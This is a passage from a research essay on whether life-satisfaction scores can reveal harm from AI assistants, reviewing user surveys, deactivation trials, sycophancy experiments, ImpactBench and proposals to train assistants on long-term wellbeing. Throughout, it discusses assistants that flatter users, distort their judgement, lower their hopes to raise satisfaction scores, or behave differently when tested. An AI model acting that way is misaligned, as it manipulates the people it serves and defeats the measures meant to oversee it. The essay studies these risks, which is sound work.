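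This objection defeats any rule that an AI should never change people's standards. But the score still fails as a test, because it rises in the same way for the teacher and for the care home's residents. We can tell the two cases apart only by using facts the score doesn't measure. The teacher's standard was making him miserable without making him a better teacher, and he can stop the therapy when he likes. The residents' wish to go outside was reasonable, and the manager could have repaired the lift.

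People can also ask for this kind of help. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer an opt-in mode designed for long-term wellbeing. Users could pick a role for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges them, and overrule it whenever they disagree. This is a good answer to much of the worry about manipulation, because the teacher approves of the change both before and after it happens, while Alice approved only afterwards. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that choice doesn't remove all paternalism, since default settings and labels still steer people.

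An assistant has more reason to help someone change how she judges her life if her request is specific and the assistant didn't prompt it. The nurse who asks for help to stop comparing herself with her sister has named the standard she wants to give up, but the tenant who asks only to feel better about her life hasn't said that she would rather get used to the damp than have it repaired.

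## What studies of AI users have measured

The tenant, the nurse and the job-seeker are hypothetical. Researchers have followed thousands of real AI users, but usually for only a few weeks. Most of these studies measured loneliness, mood or how much people liked a chatbot. Few asked people to rate their lives as a whole, and some of those that did combined the answer with others into a single score.

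### Steady satisfaction and falling confidence

Anthropic, which makes Claude, surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how users rated their life satisfaction, how capable they feel, how well they know their own minds, and their relationships. In March, about 70% said their lives were going well or very well, roughly the same share as in the general public. Among those who answered twice, life satisfaction barely changed in six months. Their average rating of their own capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, the only significant change among the four ratings. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27.

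If people were losing abilities and staying just as satisfied, a developer who watched only satisfaction would miss the loss. But the survey is weak evidence that this happened. A fall of 0.09 is about 2% of the width of the scale, and we wouldn't expect such a small change in confidence to do much to how people rate their whole lives. If individual changes in life satisfaction had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error on the average change for 624 people would be

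1.96 × 1 ÷ √624 = 0.08 points.

A real fall of 0.04 would have looked like no change.

It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the fall in confidence. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain it. Many young people start a course or a new job in September, which can make people feel less capable, and Anthropic had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude. Only 28% of the March group answered again, so the averages may leave out people who had lost interest in Claude or whose lives had got worse.

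In its study of 2,000 Claude users, Anthropic was studying its own product with questions it had written. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that the public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem thought it would have been fairly easy to use validated measures instead. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson noted the conflict of interest but found the results consistent with what he had seen.

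Anthropic also interviewed 535 of the users about their skills, and the Chinese news site Huxiu describes the results in *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) ("Is your life better since AI?"). Of those interviewed, 80% said they had gained or improved at least one skill, and 15% said one had got worse. The ratings fell most for the statement that people keep building up new knowledge and skills. Anthropic thinks users may have felt they were improving more slowly than before, rather than getting worse.

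People who had handed a skill over to AI, or felt they had lost one, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that they may count what the AI can do as part of what they can do. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided but still delivers working programs might rate her capability the same as before. Health researchers would call this reconceptualisation, because she has changed what she means by "capable". Her rating would then not reflect the lost skill, for much the same reason that a satisfaction score can fail to reflect a loss. Whether the loss matters depends on how often she will have to work without the AI.

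Tests can reveal effects that self-ratings miss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to an AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, but weak evidence of what happens over months. It also doesn't show whether people who lose a skill become less satisfied with their lives.

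How much people chatted with Claude was almost unrelated to any of the four ratings, even among the heaviest users. People who said they used AI deliberately rather than out of habit were slightly more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.17) and clearly more confident that they knew their own minds (0.36). After Anthropic adjusted for some people's tendency to give high ratings to everything, the link with life satisfaction weakened, but the link with confidence stayed fairly strong.

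Heavier users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied too, but they may also earn more. But Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. Depressed people may turn to AI more often, so neither finding shows how AI affected users.

### Taking AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by deciding at random who would stop. They recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, 84% of whom used it mostly for productivity, and asked about half to go without AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and recorded whether anyone sent ChatGPT a message from another device.

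Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met people in person more often and felt better supported. In about 8% of their written comments, they described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Their working hours didn't change significantly, and neither did their emotional state or broader wellbeing.

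People's social lives seemed to improve without a matching change in their broad wellbeing scores. That would fit the man in the simple model who gradually loses his friends and hardly reports it, except that the broad score was not a life-satisfaction score. Zhao and colleagues took it from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, a 2014 questionnaire by Su, Tay and Diener, and their main paper doesn't list the items they used. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which shares several researchers with the ChatGPT experiment, used six items from the same inventory, covering life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

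If the ChatGPT experiment used the same six items, life satisfaction made up a sixth of the total. A person could become less satisfied and less lonely without the total changing. An improvement in one item would also be hard to detect. If only the loneliness item had improved, by 0.10 standard deviations, the total would have risen by about 0.02.

The experiment could not have detected such a small change. Two weeks after it ended, the estimated effect on broader wellbeing was 0.065 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.32. This implies a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. If answers on a 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale have a standard deviation of 2, that gain would be nearly 0.4 points, which is more than Germans' satisfaction fell when they became poor. The non-significant result therefore doesn't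 rule out an effect large enough for a government to care about.

At the same follow-up, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 each, although neither difference was significant when the two weeks ended. They may have relearned how to do things for themselves, or felt proud of managing without AI. A difference that appears only after an experiment has ended is also more likely than most to be due to chance. Still, the result fits the fall in confidence among people who kept using Claude.

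The experiment has other weaknesses. Everyone knew how long they had to go without AI, and people who expected to feel better without it may have reported that they did. Participants had to be willing to give AI up for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people who value it most. About 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped pay the participants but had no part in the design or analysis.

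The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. It surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, and the study links this to less contact with other people.

This counts against the idea that people's scores stay up whatever an AI companion does to their social lives. But the wellbeing score again combined life satisfaction with loneliness, social support and belonging. Someone who sees fewer friends will probably score worse on those last three components even if she rates her life the same, so the link with human contact is partly built into the measure. Users were also not randomly assigned to companionship, and people whose friendships are already fading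 may turn to a chatbot.

### Following advice and growing attached

An AI can also affect people's lives through its advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group chatted about hobbies. The researchers measured participants' mood and wellbeing before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned.

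By then, 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. The influence is smaller than these figures suggest, because 60% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice. Still, a short talk with a chatbot is often enough to get people to act, or at least to report that they did.

Getting advice lowered people's wellbeing for a while, and two to three weeks later their wellbeing was no higher or lower than that of people who had talked about hobbies. AI advice could still be useful, because both groups had talked to a chatbot and could have gained from it. Good advice can also take longer than three weeks to help; a man who sees a doctor about his chest pain, for example, may be no happier by the end of the month. People whose chatbot had their personal details followed its advice slightly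 more often (78% against 74%) and reported higher wellbeing than those whose chatbot did not.

The temporary drop is better evidence of how easily the scores move. People's circumstances hardly changed in those 20 minutes, so the most likely explanation is that they had spent the time thinking about a problem and still had it in mind when they answered. An assistant that steers people away from their problems just before a survey could raise their scores in the same way. The drop didn't last, though, and may have been mostly a change in mood.

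Repeated conversations give an AI more opportunity to change what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to one only once. The researchers made five versions of the same model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that joked, claimed feelings and acted like a friend to one that was cold and formal.

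The table compares the friendly versions with the cold ones in the month-long trial. All the ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Friendly minus cold, average over the month | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for friendly ones |
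| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for friendly ones |

The first row looks like hedonic adaptation in both directions. With each session, people found the friendly versions 0.17 points less engaging and the cold ones 0.19 points more engaging. About half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from people getting used to a chatbot they had disliked at first. People also preferred moderately friendly versions to the friendliest one.

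People became sadder when conversations ended, even as the friendly versions lost much of their appeal. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, as can happen in addiction. The comparison may be too strong, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, and it is normal to be a little sad when something familiar ends. But people also felt less understood as the weeks went by, which we wouldn't expect in a growing friendship.

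After four weeks, talking to the chatbots had brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health. The friendly chatbots seem to have made people want more of something they enjoyed less each week. This differs from AI-shaped contentment, in which a person's satisfaction holds or rises because the AI has changed how they judge their life, as when the cellist's tutor taught her to want something it could easily supply. A developer would be unlikely to score well on life satisfaction as a result, but might score well on how often people came back.

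*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did find benefits in a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, among university students. The analysis included all participants, however little they used the app. Students given the app did slightly better on loneliness, belonging and some pleasant feelings such as calm. The social effects were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.04 in standardised units. A wellbeing app can make some people a little less lonely while a general assistant makes others a little more so, because the two affect how people spend their time in different ways.

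### Approval in the moment

Other studies have looked at whether users approve of single replies or conversations. A study by Sharma and colleagues (January 2026), summarised by Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations carried a severe risk of this, depending on which of the three was affected. The users in these conversations were mostly asking Claude repeatedly about personal and emotional decisions.

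Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their judgement, but they tended to rate such conversations poorly when they seemed to have acted on what Claude said. This suggests that people can recognise bad help once they live with the results, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on users' ratings. But while someone who sends an angry message that Claude drafted may learn within hours that it was a mistake, someone who slowly gives up on changing jobs may never get such a clear signal.

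The study of Claude conversations can't show whether flattery itself causes the approval, because people who seek reassurance may also give higher ratings. Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments published in *Science*, comparing sycophantic AI models, which flatter users and take their side, with less sycophantic ones. People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would therefore reward answers that make people less willing to reconcile.

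The month-long chatbot trial shows another problem with judging a chatbot by users' immediate approval. A company that chose between the friendly and cold versions after one session would have overestimated by a factor of almost three how much more engaging the friendly ones would be a month later.

These findings don't show that flattery raises life satisfaction. A woman can enjoy hearing that her sister is to blame and still be miserable that they no longer speak. Zhao and colleagues cite a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in which sycophantic AI made contact with other people feel like more effort and less satisfying over time, but they also list it among the studies that found little evidence of a change in overall wellbeing.

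The Claude survey allows another, much rougher comparison. Huxiu reported that clearly sycophantic replies appeared in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's in the spring, and in 1% and 0.5% by September. Life satisfaction barely changed over roughly the same months. We might have expected it to fall if flattery had been raising it, but most conversations contained no flattery even in the spring, and any effect could easily have been too small to detect among 624 people.

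### What would show AI-shaped contentment

None of these studies has shown AI-shaped contentment in a life-satisfaction score. That would require a score that rose or held steady, and evidence that people's lives had not improved to match and that the AI had changed how they judged their lives. The Claude survey found a steady score, but its data can't link that score to anything the AI did. The ChatGPT experiment can establish what caused the changes it found, but it reports no separate result for life satisfaction and didn't measure people's standards. None of the studies was designed to test for this effect, so it is too early to conclude that it doesn't exist.

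*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, a 2026 study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, measured life satisfaction with a 0 to 10 question. Its 1,284 participants averaged 4.96 around the time they signed up. People often look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a month later anyway. The study also includes only those who answered again in the fourth week, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on the app before then. A rise in the average could come from Ash, from the passage of time or from leaving out people who quit.

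*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with gratitude writing, gives people the five-statement Satisfaction with Life Scale immediately before and after they write. Their jobs and marriages don't change in between, so a higher score must come from mood, attention, a different standard or a different use of the scale. If researchers randomly assigned people to write with or without the AI, they could measure how much of the rise was due to the AI. But that would show only that an AI can briefly raise the score in an exercise designed to make people appreciate what they have.

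A convincing test would take months and need at least three groups. Researchers could recruit people who are looking for better work and give one group an assistant that helps with applications, another an assistant that mostly helps them make peace with the job they have, and the third an unrelated but equally regular activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave its comparison group word games while the others chatted with the companion chatbot Replika, so a difference between the groups can't come just from having a daily task.

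An outside survey would then ask everyone the 0 to 10 question every two months, at times the assistant couldn't choose. The researchers would also record facts such as pay, hours and applications sent, and ask people what they now expect from work. Compared with the word-game group, the results could look like this:

| Life satisfaction | Pay and hours | What people expect from work | Likeliest explanation |
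|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Better | Same | The assistant improved their lives |
| Higher | Same | Lower | AI-shaped contentment |
| Same | Worse | Lower | A loss that the score misses |
| Higher | Same | Same | Better mood, a shift of attention or a new use of the scale |

The second row alone would not show harm, since some of these people may be glad to have stopped pursuing jobs they were never going to get. Researchers could learn more by ending the conversations after six months and continuing to ask the questions for another six. If people's expectations and scores drifted back, the assistant had been sustaining the change. If neither drifted back, people might have adopted the new standard as their own, or the assistant might have changed them permanently, and the researchers would have to ask them how they saw it.

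Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two groups, when people's scores have a standard deviation of 2, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 0.2² = 1,568 people in each group.

Three groups would require about 4,700 people in total, all of whom would have to keep answering. If only 28% did, as in the Claude survey, the researchers would have to start with about 16,800. Using each person's score from before the trial would reduce the number needed, but 625 people would still be too few to detect a 0.2-point difference reliably.

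The second group also raises an ethical problem, since researchers shouldn't spend months talking people out of reasonable hopes. They could restrict that group to volunteers who have asked for help accepting their situation, but the results might not apply to people who never asked. AI companies could get closer to ordinary use, because they already compare versions of their assistants on randomly chosen users. A few months later, they could ask some of those users about their lives, including a few facts that the assistant can't persuade them to see differently, such as whether they found a job. Outside researchers would need to see the answers too, because a company might not want to publish evidence that its assistant kept people satisfied by lowering their hopes.

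## What satisfaction scores do detect, and proposals to repair them

Asking users for a few facts alongside their satisfaction is worthwhile only if the satisfaction scores contain information. There is good evidence that they do. People who become less satisfied with a job, a partner or a home are more likely to leave by the following year.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, showed that satisfaction scores predict what people do later. They used about 700,000 observations from national panels in Germany, Britain and Australia, the longest covering 34 years. They took people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year, and checked whether they had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next. They call these "get-me-out-of-here" actions, since leaving is a fairly clear sign that someone disliked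 how things were.

They then predicted each action in two ways, one using only the satisfaction score and the other using about ten facts about the person, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. Both methods also allowed for age, the year and fixed differences between people. The table shows the percentage of the variation in people's actions that each method explained, with the satisfaction score first and the facts second.

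| What people did | Germany | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved home | 9.1 / 8.9 | 17.7 / 17.3 | 19.5 / 22.0 |
| Separated | 15.4 / 15.1 | 19.2 / 18.0 | 19.3 / 19.1 |
| Changed jobs | 10.3 / 9.0 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 20.0 / 18.6 |
| Went into hospital | 13.5 / 13.2 | 16.2 / 16.5 | 12.7 / 12.9 |

The single satisfaction score predicted better than the ten facts in nine of the twelve comparisons, though in five of those the margin was less than half a percentage point. Both figures in each pair also include whatever age, the year and fixed differences between people explain, so satisfaction alone explains less than the table might suggest. The hospital results are a little disappointing, because the facts did slightly better in two countries even though they included no objective measure of health. But it is impressive that one number predicts about as well as ten facts combined, and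 better for job changes in all three countries.

The chance of leaving also falls fairly evenly with each step up the scale. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting. The pattern stayed much the same when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person only with themselves. They conclude that people somehow use a reliable numerical scale for their feelings, although no such scale exists.

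Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, reject that conclusion because a number can predict things without measuring anything. They point out that the number of Beach Boys records people have bought would probably predict arthritis, but that doesn't make it a measure of health. The example is a little unfair to Kaiser and Oswald. Record purchases would predict arthritis because the band's fans tend to be old, whereas Kaiser and Oswald allowed for age and followed the same people over time. But Pedersen and colleagues are right that prediction doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues more modestly that we should ask how close the steps are to equal, not whether they are exactly equal. The even pattern of exits suggests that they are fairly close to equal.

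If a worker's job satisfaction rises from 5 to 7 only because she now uses the numbers differently, she should be as likely to quit as before. Since people quit less when their own scores are higher, rescaling can't explain most year-to-year changes in job satisfaction. But a worker who has come to expect less is also less likely to quit. If an assistant talked her out of looking for better work, her score would rise and she would stay in the job, as the higher score predicts.

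Kaiser and Oswald studied satisfaction with parts of life. The evidence on satisfaction with life as a whole is more scattered. Scientific American mentions a study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years, and another in which teenagers' life satisfaction correlated with their later incomes. Kaiser and Oswald cite a ranking of American states by life satisfaction, adjusted for differences between residents, that correlates with a ranking based on objective data.

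### How noisy the scores are

People give similar but not identical answers when researchers ask them again. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* compared answers that the same people gave an average of about 27 days apart. It treats each answer as a true value plus a random error, so the correlation between the two answers estimates how much of the variation comes from the true values. The correlation was about 0.80 for the five-statement Satisfaction with Life Scale and about 0.67 for single questions. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites an average of 0.72 for single questions in four national panels.

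Suppose a single question has a reliability of 0.7 and answers on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2. The random error in one answer then has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.3 = 1.1 points, and the error in the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 1.1 × √2, or about 1.5 points. So we learn very little if one user's score drops by a point. But for the average change across 1,000 users, the margin of error from this noise is only about 0.1 points.

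People's scores do change over longer periods. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* found a correlation of 0.66 between scores on the five-statement scale taken six years apart. It also cites correlations of 0.73 and 0.67 between that scale and a single question, which shows that the two measure much the same thing. But both are self-reports, so if people lowered their standards, both scores would probably rise.

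### Why defenders prefer the scores to the alternatives

The economists Richard Layard and Andrew Clark have long argued that governments should judge policies by life satisfaction. Income, health and work matter because of how they affect people's lives, and satisfaction data let officials estimate how much each contributes. The OECD wants governments to use the data alongside objective measures, partly because satisfaction data can reveal growing discontent that economic statistics miss. It also calls the data an early warning sign, since low scores are associated with worse physical and mental health later. After reviewing Bond and Lang's objection and the replies to it, the OECD concluded that the consensus of more than a decade of research is that the data are meaningful.

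Defenders of the scores can also argue that replacing them with an index of health, friendship, skills and free time would require someone to choose and weight the items, while a life-satisfaction question leaves those choices to the respondent. Even if people's standards are sometimes too low, an expert's list may leave out what they care about most.

MIT's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) offers an alternative that scores how AI models behave, without relying on users' reports. It tests for 809 behaviours, some good, such as guiding a student towards her own solution, and some bad, such as doing the task for her without teaching her anything. One AI model plays the user for up to six turns, the model under test replies, and a third model judges whether the behaviour occurred.

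In 48,540 of these conversations, ten models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated user with a job offer kept demanding a definite answer. GPT-5.6 Terra stopped helping the user weigh the options and told them to turn the offer down, a reply that a real user might have given a thumbs-up.

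But the ranking of the models depends on how the results are weighted. GPT-5.6 Luna avoids bad behaviour more often than Claude Sonnet 5 if every conversation counts equally (66.3% against 63.6%), but less often if each of the 25 sets of tests counts equally (58.5% against 59.3%). Experts also disagreed about what to count. On four of the behaviours, pairs of outside reviewers gave the same verdict on 44% to 73% of conversations.

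ImpactBench uses simulated users, so an assistant can't improve its results by lowering people's hopes, but the results also don't show what happens to people. ImpactBench's designers acknowledge that a model can pass a test of supporting users' agency without making anyone more autonomous, and that their short conversations can't represent slow processes such as growing dependence or the loss of skills. They also designed the conversations to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't show how often models behave badly in ordinary use. ImpactBench is useful for identifying which models tend to take over decisions, but researchers still have to follow real users to find out whether this harms them.

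### Five repairs

The satisfaction question could also stay, with other measurements added to cover its weaknesses. The table lists five proposals.

| Repair | What it can expose behind a steady score | How an AI could still move the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about mood at random moments | Lower expectations without better days | Fill the day with small pleasures |
| Ask separately about competence, autonomy and relationships | A loss in one part of life that people no longer dwell on | Change what people mean by "capable" or "close" |
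| Ask about regret months later | Harms that people discover afterwards | Change the values people look back with |
| Compare users with people who don't use the AI | Changes that would have happened anyway | Lower users' standards, as before |
| Let outsiders do the measuring | Well-timed or slanted questions | Change the users instead of the survey |

**Mood.** Suppose an assistant has persuaded the tenant to accept her damp flat, and her life satisfaction has gone up. If her evenings there are as miserable as before, measuring her mood from moment to moment, as researchers did with dialysis patients, would show it. This method would not help with the cellist, whose evenings of generated music are pleasant. Momentary feelings can also make people seem worse off than they are. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and still be very happy.

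Mood questions also need large surveys, which is partly why the OECD dropped them from its shortest set in 2025. It added a question about pain over the past week, rated from 0 to 10. That question might be more useful for the roofer, whose back still hurts although he rates his life a 7. An assistant could lower his pain rating by distracting him from the pain, but that would still do him some good.

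Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that changes in competence, autonomy and relationships could serve as early signs of how people will do in the long run. The idea comes from self-determination theory, in which all three are basic psychological needs. Separate questions keep a strong family life from hiding a miserable job, and they detected the slight fall in confidence in the Claude survey.

Self-ratings of competence have their own weakness, because a programmer who relies on AI may count its abilities as hers. Laukkonen and colleagues also propose checking whether people who finish a task with an assistant's help learn to do it alone. Researchers can test this by taking the assistant away, and the assistant can't raise people's scores by persuading them that they are competent. But I don't think experts should choose the skills here. Someone who is glad never to fill in a tax return again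 has lost little by forgetting how. It would be better to ask people at the start which abilities they want to keep, and test those.

Questions about regret work well for mistakes that people soon notice, such as sending an angry message, but badly for Alice, because she now judges her junk food diet by her new tastes. Researchers could write down her aims at the start, show them to her a year later and ask whether she is glad that they changed. She might still say yes, but she would have to notice the change, and her explanation would help an inspector judge whether her satisfaction is informed and autonomous, as Sumner requires.

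Only a **comparison group** of similar people can show how much of users' recovery is due to a mental-health chatbot. But the comparison can't show whether a higher score means that people's lives have improved. If an assistant raises satisfaction by 0.3 points by lowering people's hopes, even a perfect randomised trial would measure a benefit of 0.3 points. Comparison groups will also get harder to find as more people use AI, and those who don't use it may pick up new standards from friends who do.

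**Outside measurement.** A statistical office can time its survey fairly and publish unwelcome results. But if a company sees its users' scores after every update, it can still choose updates that raise them, whoever runs the survey. The office could limit this by reporting only large falls, though developers would then learn less about what helps people. Tests of behaviour have the same problem. ImpactBench suggests that developers use failures on such tests in training, which would make the tests targets too. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

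A lowered standard is harder to expose than the other causes of a steady score, because all five proposed repairs to the scores can miss it. If the tenant is cheerful at home, feels capable and close to her friends, and doesn't regret giving up on getting the flat fixed after seeing what she once wanted, the main remaining complaint is that the flat is still damp, which an inspector could establish with a moisture meter without asking her anything.

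### An assistant that aims at long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in wellbeing mode in which the provider would contact users days or weeks after a conversation. The provider would first use their answers to evaluate the mode, and later to train it if the answers prove to be valid signals. For evaluation, Anderson and colleagues suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a broader questionnaire called the PERMA Profiler, and outcomes specific to the user's problem.

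The proposals describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first rewards individual replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. The second uses another model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out for the user. The third compares whole conversations and favours those that leave people with less regret or a clearer view of their situation.

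The second kind deals with the problem that results arrive long after the replies that caused them. Suppose the second model predicts the user's later satisfaction after each reply, and a reply earns the change in the prediction:

credit for a reply = new prediction − previous prediction.

If the prediction starts at 6.0 and moves to 6.2, 6.1 and 6.5, the three replies earn 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. The total is 0.5, which is the last prediction minus the first. So the method divides the credit among the replies without changing the goal. If lowering a user's hopes would raise her later score, each reply that lowers them a little will earn part of the credit. Anderson and colleagues recognise that such methods don't help specify the goal, which somebody must do first.

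One proposal is to make helpfulness, support, truthfulness and the user's agency separate targets, and to set limits during training on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement. The limits matter more than the number of goals, because if a developer simply averages life satisfaction and competence, a one-point gain in satisfaction makes up for a one-point loss of competence. A rule that competence may not fall below its starting level prevents that trade, however much satisfaction rises.

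Anderson and colleagues reply to four objections:

- **Immediate approval is the right default, and an assistant that pushes back will annoy people.** They would leave the default alone and add the new mode beside it. This answers the objection, but people who most enjoy flattery may never turn the mode on.
- **Long-term results are too hard to measure, and collecting them threatens privacy.** They agree about the difficulty and want follow-ups to be voluntary and brief. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which can also affect people's lives, and nobody audits the results. That is a good reason to measure more, but it doesn't show that a few noisy answers can train a model.
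- **The mode would impose somebody's values.** Besides letting users choose the assistant's role and overrule it, they would have it briefly explain its reasons whenever it disagrees.
- **Better product design would be enough.** They expect a model trained for approval to keep working against any coaching features built on top of it. This is plausible, but it is a prediction that a company could test by comparing the two approaches.

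The research on adaptation that they cite also counts against their own measure. They use it to show that momentary boosts may not last, and conclude that assistants should aim at longer-term results. But life satisfaction adapts too, over months and years. A follow-up after six months would filter out a pleasant evening, as they intend, but it might also miss much of the benefit of a repaired flat or the harm of a lost friendship, because people would have got used to them. People can also, like the cellist, score higher on the Satisfaction with Life Scale by wanting less.

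This is a serious problem for anyone who trains a model on the scale, but less so for anyone who uses the scale alongside other measures for evaluation, as Anderson and colleagues suggest. A study could pair the scale with facts about the decision in question, such as whether a user who wanted to leave a bad job has left.

Laukkonen and colleagues are warier of optimisation. They warn against systems that treat wellbeing as a single objective to maximise, because people should direct their own lives. They want long-term studies that measure autonomy, skills and resilience as well as mood, and that show whether an assistant helps people grow or makes them dependent. Both proposals give users the choice and avoid relying on one number. They differ mainly on how soon to train on the results. It seems wiser to spend some years measuring first, because so little is known about what raises users'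 scores.

### An alarm, not a target

A more modest proposal is to treat a falling score as a warning but never to treat a steady one as proof of success. If adaptation tends to hide losses, a loss that still lowers scores is probably large or lasting, but many losses could occur while scores stay steady.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an assistant is doing its users serious harm. If it is, people's adaptation leaves only a 40% chance that a survey will detect a fall in satisfaction. If it isn't, there is a 5% chance of a fall for some other reason. After a fall, the chance that the assistant is harmful is

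(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 67%.

After a steady score, it is

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 14%.

The fall more than triples the suspicion, but the steady score reduces it only from 20% to 14%.

The result depends on the kind of harm. Scores usually stay low while people are unemployed, so suppose they have a 90% chance of detecting that harm. A steady score would then reduce the probability of the harm from 20% to under 3%. Steady scores never prove success, but they are fairly good evidence that an assistant hasn't put large numbers of its users out of work. They are poor evidence that it hasn't weakened their friendships.

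Satisfaction scores can also fall when an AI is serving people well. An assistant that shows a woman how badly her employer underpays her may help her while lowering her satisfaction. Discussing a problem can also lower people's wellbeing for a while, as in the British trial of personal advice. A recession would lower everyone's scores, which is one more reason to have a comparison group.

Slow losses cause the opposite problem, because an alarm that responds only to a sharp drop since the last survey may never go off for people who gradually see less of their friends. Comparing each survey with the first one would catch a gradual decline if people adapt only partly. If they adapt completely, the alarm still won't go off, and only a question about how often they see their friends would reveal the loss.

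A satisfaction score used as an alarm can become a target too. If a regulator fined a company every time its users' satisfaction fell, the company would have the same reason as the care home's manager to keep people content by the cheapest means. The regulator should instead investigate when satisfaction falls, and base any penalty on what it finds out about users' lives.
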